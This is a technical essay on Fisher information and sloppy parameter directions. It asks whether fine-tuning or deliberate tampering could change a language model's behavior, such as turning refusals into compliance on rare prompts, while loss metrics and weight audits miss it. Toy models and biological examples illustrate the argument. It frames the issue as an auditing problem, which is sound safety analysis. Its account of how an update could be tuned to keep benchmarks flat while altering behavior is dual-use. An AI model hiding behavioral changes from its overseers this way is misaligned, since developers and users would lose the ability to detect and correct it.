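# Can sloppy parameter directions hide behavioral changes introduced by fine-tuning?

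## Fisher information, stiff and sloppy directions, and what audits measure

A mathematical model with many adjustable parameters is sloppy if a few combinations of them, called stiff, control most of its predictions, while many other combinations, called sloppy, can change enormously with little effect. The idea comes from systems biology and statistical physics, where it helps explain how a model can predict well even when its parameters can't be determined precisely. It also applies to neural networks, whose parameters, called weights, can number in the billions. Sloppiness in these networks raises a safety question because developers routinely fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. If many combinations of weights barely affect the scores that developers watch, then fine-tuning or deliberate tampering might change a model's behavior along those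 combinations without changing the scores.

Whether that can happen depends on what the scores average over, so we first define some terms. A language model takes a text x and uses its weights θ to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + D, where the *update* D lists the change to each weight.

The usual score is the loss, which is the average, over some test text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. KL divergence instead compares two models. For a given input, it is the average of log(original probability / new probability), weighted by the original model's probabilities and measured in nats. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities on that input. Averaging it over a collection of inputs, called the *reference distribution*, gives a single number.

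### What a small update costs

Take one input x, and let p(y) be the original model's probability for output y and p_D(y) the probability after the update. The KL divergence on this input is

KL(D) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log p_D(y)], summed over all outputs y.

At D = 0 the models agree, so the sum is zero. Its slope there is −Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, the slope equals −∇Σ p(y), which is also zero because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are.

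That leaves the quadratic term, with the matrix of second derivatives −Σ p(y) ∇²log p(y). Writing out the second derivative of a logarithm splits this matrix in two. One part is again a derivative of Σ p(y) and vanishes. The other part is

F_x = Σ p(y) s(y) s(y)ᵀ, where s(y) = ∇log p(y).

The average of F_x over the reference distribution is the Fisher information matrix F, and the result is

average KL ≈ ½ DᵀFD.

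*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) goes through these steps for the weights of a language model and uses the result to build a method for editing single facts. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the same expansion, with an error of third order in D, and points out that KL divergence, which generally depends on the order of the two models, is symmetric in this approximation.

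To first order, the update shifts the log-probability of y by s(y)ᵀD. DᵀFD is therefore the average squared shift, and the KL divergence is approximately half of it. An update that typically shifts log-probabilities by 0.1, a relative change of about 10% in the probabilities, produces a KL divergence of around 0.005 nats.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … span the whole space of weights, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in descending order. Any update is a sum of moves along them, D = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and the cost separates:

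average KL ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …).

A *stiff direction* is an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, so a short move along it changes the outputs a lot on the reference distribution. A *sloppy direction* has a small eigenvalue, so a long move along it changes them little. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues found in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* that the eigenvalues typically span a factor of a million. With that range, a move along the sloppiest direction has to be a thousand times longer than one along the stiffest to have the same effect.

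Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, call a model sloppy only if its Fisher eigenvalues are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over several decades, with a matching hierarchy in how far its predictions can range. Having some small eigenvalues is not enough. In a sloppy model, each parameter combination matters less than the one before it by a roughly constant factor, so any boundary between stiff and sloppy combinations has to be chosen. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) recounts an earlier study of an electrical generator with eleven adjustable parameters, whose Fisher eigenvalues ran over eleven decades. The study described the generator as effectively six-dimensional, but only at a cut-off of one hundredth.

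A sensible eigenvalue cut-off depends on how much change one tolerates and how far the parameters might move. By the formula above, a step of length L along an eigenvector causes a change of less than ε nats if the corresponding eigenvalue is below 2ε/L². A direction that is negligible for a light fine-tune can therefore matter a good deal for a heavy one.

The pattern first appeared in a model of growth-factor signaling in PC12 cells, a rat cell line. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, by Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, describes how Brown and colleagues fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Each parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully tight predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. Gutenkunst's group then examined 17 models from the systems-biology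 literature, on subjects from circadian rhythms to metabolism. All of them had sloppy spectra, and in all but one the eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude. The eigenvectors also mixed many parameters together, so a sloppy direction rarely corresponded to a single parameter.

Radioactive decay shows where sloppiness comes from. The signal from a mixture of isotopes is a sum of decaying exponentials that all have much the same shape, so if one decay speeds up and another slows down, the sum hardly changes. For a mixture of twelve common isotopes, Waterfall and colleagues calculated that the smallest eigenvalue was ten billion times smaller than the largest. They assumed the correct model and complete data, so a shortage of measurements cannot explain the difference. Whether better-chosen experiments can make sloppy parameters measurable is a separate dispute. Not every model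 is sloppy; when a plane is fitted to a cloud of points, the eigenvalues are all about the same size.

Physicists have since found sloppy spectra in quantum Monte Carlo calculations, interatomic potentials and particle accelerators. Most of that work examined how well data determine parameters. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) instead examines how well a system performs its task. Its examples include photoreceptor arrays and the neural circuit that sets the rhythm of a crab's stomach, and it too finds many directions along which parameters can move very far with almost no loss of performance.

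Quinn and colleagues distinguish the small eigenvalues of sloppy models from eigenvalues of exactly zero, which appear when some change of parameters leaves every prediction identical. Such an exact symmetry cannot hide a behavioral change, because the outputs stay the same on every input. The worrying directions have small eigenvalues on one set of inputs and large effects on another.

### The reference distribution decides what counts as sloppy

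F is an average over inputs, so a direction can be sloppy either because the update changes the outputs slightly on all inputs or because it changes them drastically on inputs that the reference distribution rarely or never contains. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and an update shifts the model's answers to that prompt by 5 nats, enough to turn a refusal into compliance. The average KL divergence rises by only 0.00005 nats, which no realistic benchmark would show.

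A fine-tuning update D could hide a behavioral change if DᵀFD is small when F is averaged over ordinary text but large when F is averaged over the inputs where the behavior matters. This is possible because the two Fisher matrices can have different eigenvectors.

In an early biological example, *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology* (Daniels, Chen and colleagues, 2008) examined a 36-parameter model of a protein that keeps daily time in cyanobacteria. It mapped the parameter sets that reproduced the protein's measured behavior at three temperatures. The acceptable region rotated and shifted as the temperature changed, so some parameter changes that were harmless at one temperature spoiled the fit at another. But each temperature constrained only a few stiff directions, so plenty of parameter sets worked at all three. Many directions therefore stayed sloppy at every temperature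 tested, and moving along them could not hide a change at one temperature that would show up at another.

A language model predicts each token partly from the tokens it has already generated, so altering the model can also change its later inputs. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies the KL formula to vectors added to a model's internal activations and averages its Fisher matrix over text that the unaltered model wrote. The altered model may write text that this average does not cover.

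Yang and colleagues chose MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, as their reference distribution. They estimated the sensitivity of each weight on 1,000 MMLU questions, then wrote new facts into the model with a Fisher penalty on changes to the sensitive weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the edits scored 99.90 out of 100 for taking hold but only 75.68 for leaving neighboring facts alone. AlphaEdit, an earlier method with no Fisher penalty, scored 73.25 on the second measure. So one can change chosen behaviors while limiting changes to the weights that a benchmark depends on. The damage to neighboring facts shows that protecting MMLU does not protect everything else, and the gain over AlphaEdit is too small to credit the Fisher penalty with most of the success.

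### Where the formula stops holding

The quadratic cost is a local approximation, and it is weakest along sloppy directions. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) points out that the quadratic term is by definition tiny in these directions, so higher-order terms end up limiting how far one can go. However, randomly sampling good parameter sets for the growth-factor model, which does not rely on the quadratic formula, gave a similar spectrum, although the straight sloppy directions became curved surfaces.

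The formula can badly underestimate the KL divergence. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example, a model with one parameter and four possible outputs, three of which start with probabilities of a few in a billion. Raising the parameter makes these rare outputs exponentially more likely, but at the starting point they contribute almost nothing to F, so the direction looks extremely sloppy. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.1 nats for a step of about 2,900, when the true divergence is about 8,600 nats. A step of roughly 6 is enough to reach 0.1 nats. Real fine-tuning need not behave like this, but a hidden change of behavior could look similar, with an output too rare to register in F becoming dominant. The formula can also overestimate the divergence. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language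 Models*, neither the true KL divergence nor its Fisher approximation is an upper bound on the other.

Another weakness of eigenvalues is that they depend on the units of the parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, give the example of converting a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz. The conversion changes the corresponding row and column of F by a factor of 1,000, which changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. A change of coordinates can even remove sloppiness altogether. Fitting a polynomial is very sloppy if the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, but if the same polynomial is written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which have quite distinct shapes, all the eigenvalues are equal.

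Neural networks inherently have a version of this problem. In a two-layer network with ReLU units (which pass positive signals through and block negative ones), multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the other by α leaves the outputs unchanged. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, use this rescaling to show that the usual measures of the loss's sharpness can be made arbitrarily large. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces the problem to an unstated choice of how to measure distance between weights, and restores consistent eigenvalues by making that choice explicit.

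Systems biologists mostly deal with the problem by taking logarithms of their parameters, so that only relative changes count. For a language model, the natural convention is ordinary distance between the weights as stored. Whether a direction is "stiff" or "sloppy" depends on the convention chosen. The KL divergence between the model before and after fine-tuning compares only outputs, so it is the same under any convention. A measured KL divergence is therefore firmer evidence than the claim that an update lies in a sloppy direction.

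### Fisher matrix, Hessian and loss

In this literature, *curvature* can mean either the Hessian or the Fisher matrix, and the two can differ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it depends on the tokens that occur in the test text. The Fisher matrix is an average over possible outputs, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. Only the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that, for common kinds of model, the difference between the two matrices shrinks as the model fits its data better and disappears when the fit is perfect.

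The loss can also stay the same while the KL divergence grows. If an update makes the correct token more likely on half of the inputs and less likely on the other half, the two shifts cancel in the average loss, but both add to the KL divergence because it depends on squared shifts. Benchmark accuracy is even coarser than loss because it changes only when the model's chosen answer changes.

Nobody computes the full Fisher matrix of a language model, because a single weight matrix can have around ten million entries, and its Fisher matrix would then have a hundred trillion. Yang and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which gives one sensitivity per weight. *OptRot* (2025), which uses the KL formula to limit the damage from storing weights at lower precision, treats each layer separately and factors its Fisher matrix into two smaller ones. A diagonal approximation discards the compensating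 combinations of parameters that make models sloppy, so it can rate two weights as sensitive even when the effects of changing both together would cancel out. Many papers also replace the model's own outputs with the observed ones, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture curvature.

### Loss metrics and weight audits

Developers can check what fine-tuning did in two broad ways. A *loss metric* is any average score over test inputs, such as loss, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) or accuracy on a benchmark. It misses changes in behavior that those inputs don't trigger. A *weight audit* inspects the weights or the update D for signs of changed behavior. The simplest audit measures the length of D and which layers it is concentrated in.

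More detailed audits use *singular vectors*. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum, W = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …, where the input directions w are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions u. Each term takes the component of the input along w, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along u. This decomposition is computed from the matrix alone, without test inputs, so a large singular value does not prove stiffness. A term with a large σ can still have little effect on the model's outputs for inputs from the reference distribution if those inputs seldom have a component along its w.

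Fine-tuning often uses *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the update has at most 16 nonzero singular values. The KL formula also applies to these updates. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) uses it for LoRA in models that generate data by gradually transforming noise. An update's low rank doesn't determine whether it is sloppy, because its singular directions may be stiff, sloppy or a mixture.

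Loss metrics and weight audits fail in different circumstances. Within a fixed KL budget, an update can travel furthest along the sloppiest directions, so a large hidden move is exactly the kind that a measurement of length would pick up. To pass both checks, an update has to be unremarkable in size and shape, cheap on the reference distribution, and powerful on the inputs where the behavior shows. Four questions decide how close any given case comes to that:

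1. Which directions in weight space moved?
2. What behavior changed?
3. What did the loss or the benchmarks register?
4. What did an inspection of the weights register, or what would it have registered had anyone made one?

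## A two-parameter model in which a hidden change becomes visible

Take a sample that contains two radioactive isotopes in equal amounts, one decaying at rate a and the other at rate b. Its total signal at time t is

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt).

Quinn and colleagues introduce the geometry of sloppiness with this model, which is small enough to work out in full. Let a = 1 and b = 1.5, and suppose an instrument measures y at t = 1, 2 and 3, with random errors of standard deviation 1. These three measurements serve as the reference distribution. The behavior of interest is the second isotope's contribution to the signal, exp(−bt), which the instrument never measures separately.

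*The Geometry of Sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) shows that, with errors of this kind, the KL divergence between two settings of a and b is exactly half the sum of the squared differences between their predicted readings. We can therefore check the quadratic formula against this exact value.

### Two steps of the same length

A small increase in a changes y(t) at the rate −t exp(−at), and a small increase in b changes it at the rate −t exp(−bt). Each entry of the Fisher matrix is a sum of products of these slopes over the three times:

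- F_aa = Σ t² exp(−2at) = 0.2309
- F_bb = Σ t² exp(−2bt) = 0.0608
- F_ab = Σ t² exp(−(a+b)t) = 0.1140

The eigenvalues are 0.288 and 0.0036, a ratio of about 80. Two eigenvalues are too few for a sloppy spectrum in the strict sense, but enough to show the effect. Moving along the stiff eigenvector, (0.894, 0.448), speeds up both decays. Moving along the sloppy eigenvector, (−0.448, 0.894), slows the first decay and speeds up the second, so the two changes nearly cancel in the sum.

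Now move a distance of 0.2 along each eigenvector.

| | Original | Stiff step | Sloppy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.000 | 1.179 | 0.910 |
| b | 1.500 | 1.590 | 1.679 |
| Sum at t = 1 | 0.591 | 0.512 | 0.589 |
| Sum at t = 2 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.197 |
| Sum at t = 3 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.072 |
| Second term at t = 1 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.187 |
| Quadratic cost (nats) | – | 0.00576 | 0.000072 |
| Exact cost (nats) | – | 0.00461 | 0.000127 |

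The sloppy step reduces the second term at t = 1 by 16%, nearly twice as much as the stiff step does, although its exact cost is one thirty-sixth of the stiff step's. The sum at t = 1 hardly changes because the first term rises from 0.368 to 0.402, which offsets the reduction.

An error of 1 is larger than any of these signals, so a single set of readings would reveal neither step. Reducing the error to 0.01 multiplies every cost by 10,000 and leaves their ratios unchanged. The stiff step then shifts the three readings by 7.9, 4.9 and 2.3 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The sloppy step shifts them by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1, which looks like noise, but the second term on its own shifts by 3.7 standard deviations.

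Suppose someone also measures the second term alone, once, at t = 1, with the error again set to 1. This reading doesn't depend on a, so it changes only F_bb, adding 0.223² = 0.0498. The small eigenvalue rises from 0.0036 to 0.042, while the large one barely changes, from 0.288 to 0.300. The exact divergence caused by the same sloppy step increases sixfold, to 0.00079 nats.

A fourth reading of the sum would help much less. Even at the best time (about t = 0.37), it would raise the small eigenvalue only to 0.0077. Matching the effect of one reading of the second term would take twelve rounds of the original three readings, or 36 readings. By analogy, a larger benchmark of the same kind is a poor way to look for a change that barely affects the answers to the benchmark's questions.

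Swapping the two rates, so that a = 1.5 and b = 1, moves the parameters a distance of 0.71 but leaves the sum y(t) identical at every time, so no measurement of the sum can detect the change. This exact symmetry is harmless only if the sum is the only output that matters. Measuring the second term alone reveals the swap, because that term rises from 0.223 to 0.368 at t = 1.

### Why the quadratic estimate is wrong

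The exact cost of the sloppy step is 1.76 times the quadratic estimate because exponentials curve upward. If the slopes at the starting point stayed constant, the three sums would change by −0.0069, +0.0065 and +0.0074. Curvature adds between 0.003 and 0.005 to each. At t = 1 this cancels most of the fall, so the sum there looks steady, but at t = 2 and t = 3 it makes the rise larger. Gutenkunst and colleagues warned of such errors in the quadratic estimate along sloppy directions.

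The error in the quadratic estimate depends on the direction of the step. A step of 0.2 in the opposite sloppy direction produces a change of 0.000081 nats, only 12% above the estimate. A step straight along the eigenvector also doesn't produce the smallest possible change for its length. Dufresne and colleagues use multiscale sloppiness, which drops the quadratic approximation and takes the ratio of the largest to the smallest exact change among all steps of a given length. For steps of 0.2 in this example, that ratio is roughly 170, about twice the ratio of the eigenvalues.

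The such step that raises the loss least ends near a = 1.104, b = 1.329, about five degrees from the reversed sloppy direction. It raises the loss by 0.000044 nats, a third as much as the sloppy step in the table, and raises the second term from 0.223 to 0.265, a slightly larger change than the sloppy step produces. Someone who optimized an update to keep the loss flat would tend to find steps like this one, which deviate from the straight sloppy direction. The quadratic formula can therefore overstate how well a straight sloppy step hides a behavioral change and understate how well a carefully chosen step can hide one.

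### The trade-off between size and loss

Both steps in the table have a length of 0.2, so an audit that measured only length could not tell them apart. An audit that measured the loss could, because one step raises the loss much more than the other.

Suppose the steps are instead matched by their effect in nats. The quadratic approximation, which holds for very small steps, implies that a sloppy step has to be √(0.288/0.0036) ≈ 8.9 times as long as a stiff step to have the same effect. To match the exact effect of the stiff step in the table, 0.0046 nats, a sloppy step has to be about 0.64 long in either direction, which is only 3.2 times as long as the stiff step. The ratio is smaller because higher-order terms make the effect grow much faster along the sloppy direction than the eigenvalues suggest.

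The longer step changes behavior more. Moving 0.64 toward a smaller a and a larger b reduces the second term at t = 1 from 0.223 to 0.126, about five times the change from the stiff step. Both steps affect the loss equally, so a developer who watches only the loss can't distinguish them, but an auditor who has the original parameters and measures how far they moved would flag the sloppy step first.

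A step length of 0.64 tells the auditor that the parameters moved, but not whether the second term rose or fell, and an honest refit to new data might also move them that far. Knowing the direction of the step helps more. The auditor can then calculate what the step did to the second isotope, because this model has only two parameters and a formula for each term, whereas neural networks have no such formula.

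### Can the right experiments pin down every parameter?

In the example, one well-chosen measurement exposed the sloppy direction. Systems biologists have argued over whether well-chosen measurements can do the same in large models. After surveying 17 biological models, Gutenkunst and colleagues advised modelers to focus on the quality of their predictions rather than on parameter values. Their analysis assumed continuous, noise-free measurements of every chemical species in a model, but it did not search for new experimental conditions that would separate the parameters.

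In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues did search for complementary experiments, using the same 48-parameter model of growth-factor signaling. They simulated 164,500 candidates, each combining a dose of one or both growth factors with hundredfold increases or decreases in up to three proteins. Fisher matrices from separate experiments add, just as the extra reading of the second term added to F above, so a greedy algorithm could pick the best single experiment, then the one that best complemented it, and so on.

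The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. Five complementary experiments determined all 48, and all the individual parameters too. Neither choosing the experiments that were most informative on their own nor choosing at random determined all 48 directions, even with 20 experiments. The algorithm also needed a variety of interventions. When Apgar's group allowed only the growth-factor doses to vary, it never determined more than 25 directions, however many experiments it added.

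The chemistry explains part of this success. An enzyme's behavior depends on its top speed and on the concentration of its target molecule at which it reaches half that speed. When the target is scarce, only the ratio of these two numbers affects the reaction, so raising both by the same factor changes almost nothing. Some of the chosen experiments supplied an enzyme with plenty of its target, which made the two numbers matter separately. Measuring the second isotope alone works for the same reason, since the two changes no longer cancel.

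Apgar and colleagues also pointed out that if a direction remains undetermined for lack of such experiments, a prediction that depends on it, such as the effect of a drug, could be badly wrong even though the model fits all the existing data. They noted that a treatment whose effect depends on such a direction might be a poor therapy but an excellent experiment for calibrating the model.

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, replied that part of the improvement came from a much larger number of effective data points. According to Transtrum's lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design* (2017), the original study had 68 data points covering a few of the species, whereas the simulated experiments measured every species at 100 time points with 10% errors, giving about 200 times as many measurements.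 The eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, so the model was still sloppy. But Transtrum also writes that Apgar's three main conclusions still hold: all the parameters can be estimated accurately, the chosen experiments make biochemical sense, and no fundamental limit on accuracy appears.

More data cannot account for the whole result, since Apgar's random and best-single selections fell short even with four times as many experiments. The amount of data needed still affects how practical the method is. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) found that randomly varied perturbations could make a model with 29 dynamic parameters almost non-sloppy, but only with up to 1,000 data points from roughly as many different experiments.

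In *Reply to Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) answered that the parameters are knowable in principle and that their uncertainty depends on which experiments one combines. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) developed the approach further on the same pathway, again with simulated experiments.

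### Sloppy parameters can still be identifiable

Some of the disagreement came from treating "sloppy" as a synonym for "impossible to determine". A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would fix its value, and practically identifiable if realistic, noisy data would confine it to a bounded range. Sloppiness is a measure of how well the data fix some combinations of parameters relative to others, not of how well they fix any one combination.

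Dufresne and colleagues show that two perfect readings of the two-isotope signal are enough to recover both rates, apart from the question of which is which. Write p = exp(−a) and q = exp(−b). The readings at t = 1 and t = 2 are then p + q = 0.5910 and p² + q² = 0.1851. Squaring the first and subtracting the second gives 2pq, so pq = 0.0821, and p and q are the two solutions of

z² − 0.5910z + 0.0821 = 0,

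namely 0.368 and 0.223. The parameters are perfectly identifiable up to the swap. But if the second reading is too high by just 0.01, the solutions become 0.397 and 0.194, and the estimate of the second term is off by almost three times the error in the reading. The two errors nearly cancel in the sum, as they do along the sloppy direction.

In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) tested six biological models, including the growth-factor one. All six were sloppy, but perfect data would determine all their parameters, at least locally. For a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters, adding designed experiments reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7% and the worst to 10.5%, although the model stayed sloppy. They explain geometrically that if better data halve the uncertainty in every direction, all the parameters become more certain, but the ratio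 between the largest and smallest uncertainties stays the same.

Reducing sloppiness can be the wrong goal. For a network of six genes, Chis and colleagues designed one set of experiments to minimize the spread of the eigenvalues and another to maximize the smallest eigenvalue. The first set produced a spectrum more than 20 times narrower, but the second gave more accurate parameters, with an average confidence interval of 17%, compared with 23% for the first. Similarly, a test exposes a hidden update if the loss rises enough along the update's direction, however much it rises along others.

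### When the model itself is wrong

Apgar's simulations assumed that the model had the right structure, as the paper acknowledged. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, examined what happens when it does not. They built a more detailed, 70-parameter version of the signaling model to stand in for reality. They used it to simulate Apgar's five experiments, then fitted the original 48-parameter model to the results.

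The fit failed. With 7,000 data points, an adequate model should have had a total squared error of about 7,000, in units of the noise, but the error never fell below 96,000. The new conditions had brought out chemical details that the simpler model left out, and White's group estimated that describing them would take about 60 parameters. The 48 parameters were still fairly well constrained, to within about 40%, but the predictions were so uncertain that they covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. The same model had earlier made accurate predictions with most of its parameters almost unconstrained.

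Since that "reality" was itself a model, White and colleagues also ran a test with laboratory data, using a six-parameter model of how cells in the mouse intestine repair their DNA after two doses of radiation. The model fitted the original 19 experiments tolerably well and reproduced the difference in effect between a large dose followed by a small one and the reverse. After the group added 16 more experiments, nine of them under newly designed conditions, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the noise, and the model could no longer predict that difference. White and colleagues hypothesize, based on two cases, that many complex systems impose such a limit.

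The two sides are largely compatible. Apgar's group showed that complementary experiments can determine sloppy parameters if the model is right, and White's group showed that the same experiments may reveal that it is wrong. The second problem mostly doesn't arise for a fine-tuned neural network, because the weights are the system under test, not an approximation of another system. An auditor who has the weights has no parameters to estimate but still needs to find complementary tests. Apgar's algorithm could rank candidate experiments because each one combined known doses with changes to known proteins, and because the algorithm could calculate a Fisher matrix for each. Someone testing a language model has no comparable list of prompts to choose from.

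## Sloppy spectra in trained neural networks

The two-isotope model is sloppy because its two exponentials have similar shapes. In neural networks, much of the sloppiness comes from the data. The simplest case is a linear model that predicts y = wᵀx from an input x, with errors of standard deviation 1. Changing w by D shifts the prediction by Dᵀx, so the average KL divergence is ½DᵀCD, where C is the average of xxᵀ over the reference distribution. The Fisher matrix of this model is therefore C, the correlation matrix of the inputs. If the inputs have hardly any component in some direction, the weights can move a long way in that direction with little change to the model's predictions on the reference distribution.

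Photographs have many such directions because neighboring pixels nearly match. Suppose two pixels have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The eigenvalues of C are then 1.99 and 0.01. If one pixel's weight rises by d and the other's falls by d, the mean squared change in the prediction is only 0.02d². On an unnatural image where one pixel is 1 and the other is −1, the squared change is 4d², 200 times as much.

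### Image data and the networks trained on them

*Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) found the same pattern in deep networks. The input correlations of typical image datasets had a few large eigenvalues, then a long tail spread evenly over an exponentially large range. The Hessian and Fisher matrices of networks trained on those images had similar tails. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) found similar spectra in one-second recordings of birds and in Wikipedia text. For the text, it used the internal vectors of a language model, BERT, rather than the words themselves.

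*The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025) plots the data, Fisher, Hessian and related spectra for networks trained on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object). The networks ranged from fully connected ones with a single hidden layer to a ten-layer residual network. The plots cover ten orders of magnitude for CIFAR-10 and sixteen for MNIST, but these ranges combine several matrices. The 3,000 or so largest Fisher eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 network alone span roughly six orders of magnitude.

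Mao also proves that the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues can't exceed the sum of the input correlation's eigenvalues times a factor that depends on the size of the weights. A similar bound relates each layer's spectrum to the signals entering that layer. The bounds are loose, and the proof that sloppy inputs produce sloppy signals deeper in the network covers only special cases. For real networks, the evidence for that step comes from the measured spectra.

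Chaudhari, Yang and Mao conclude in *The Role of Data in the Sloppiness of Deep Networks* that weights can change by large amounts along directions with small eigenvalues without affecting the loss. A small eigenvalue alone supports this only for small changes, but Mao's thesis contains a more direct test. To bound a network's error on new data, Mao added random noise to all its weights at once. The noise had variance 1/(2(n−1)λ + ε) along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, where n is the number of training examples and ε is a constant, so it was largest in the sloppy directions.

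Noisy copies of an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 600 units, trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, misclassified about 8.9% of test images. Mao's figures for a larger network, with 0.8 million weights, imply that such noise is seven to ten times as long as the distance from the initial weights to the trained ones. An 8.9% error rate is little damage for so large a change in the weights, but a benchmark would still have detected it because Mao had trained these networks to nearly perfect accuracy. Measuring the length of the update would also have revealed the change. Mao did not examine how the noise affected the networks' behavior on inputs other than digits.

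In the larger network, only 2,429 Hessian eigenvalues exceeded ε/(2(n−1)), the value below which ε dominates the noise formula. Mao takes this count as the network's effective dimension. Like the electrical generator's six dimensions, the count depends on a cut-off, which here falls as the number of training examples grows.

### Non-sloppy data and shuffled labels

If sloppiness in the data causes the sloppy Hessian spectrum, data without it should produce a different spectrum. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) replaced MNIST digits with random patterns and obtained a very different Hessian spectrum from the same architecture. Mao ran a more controlled version, with labels from a randomly initialized network and inputs of 200 random numbers each. The ith eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix was proportional to exp(−ci), so the largest was 1.2 times the smallest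 when c = 0.001 and about 400 million times when c = 0.1.

On the first kind of data, the Fisher and Hessian spectra of the trained networks dropped sharply after the first hundred or so eigenvalues and then stayed flat. On the second, they kept falling, by about three orders of magnitude over the eigenvalues Mao plotted. The range is probably smaller partly because every input direction feeds every unit of the first layer, so a single eigenvalue of the data can appear many times in the network's spectrum.

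The labels also affect how sloppy the spectrum is. When Mao replaced up to 60% of the MNIST labels with random ones, the spectrum became less sloppy although the images were the same. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, trained a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 weights on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. About ten Fisher eigenvalues, one for each class, stood well above the rest. The others spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale across many orders of magnitude and thousands of dimensions, which matches the strict definition of a sloppy model. Shuffling the labels had a similar effect to Mao's random labels. The network still fitted its training data perfectly, but the number of medium and large eigenvalues grew during training while the number of the smallest fell.

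Bauer's group reports that the even spread emerges during training, but Mao describes the spectra as qualitatively the same from initialization to the end of training. The two used different networks, and Mao compared only the shapes of the curves, after multiplying the initial curve by a thousand. Bauer's estimate is the better evidence on this point because it extends much further into the tail, where the change occurs.

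### One path through prediction space

A spectrum describes small parameter changes around a single network. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared entire training runs in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. The team included Transtrum and Sethna, who had earlier studied sloppy models in physics and biology. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, random starting weights and other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, for a total of 151,407 models.

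Networks with different architectures have no weights in common, so the group compared their predictions. Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training images. Nine of the ten are free to vary, so each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. For one image, the distance between models with probabilities p and q was −log Σ √(p(y)q(y)), summed over the ten classes, and the group averaged this over all the images. They then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved the distances between models.

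Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure by the group's measure, and fifty preserved 98%. On 10,000 test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment, with 792 models trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, gave 84% and 96%. The runs started near the prediction that every class is equally likely and approached the correct labels along similar curves. Architecture affected the route most, followed by the optimizer. A large residual network took much the same route as a small one but got further with the same number of updates. Networks that had first learned random labels also soon rejoined the common route.

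*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* explains how such a path can arise in linear models. If r is the list of prediction errors on the n training examples, one step of gradient descent turns it into

r_{t+1} = (I − αK) r_t,

where α is the step size and K contains the inner products between training inputs, divided by n. K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix C. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ.

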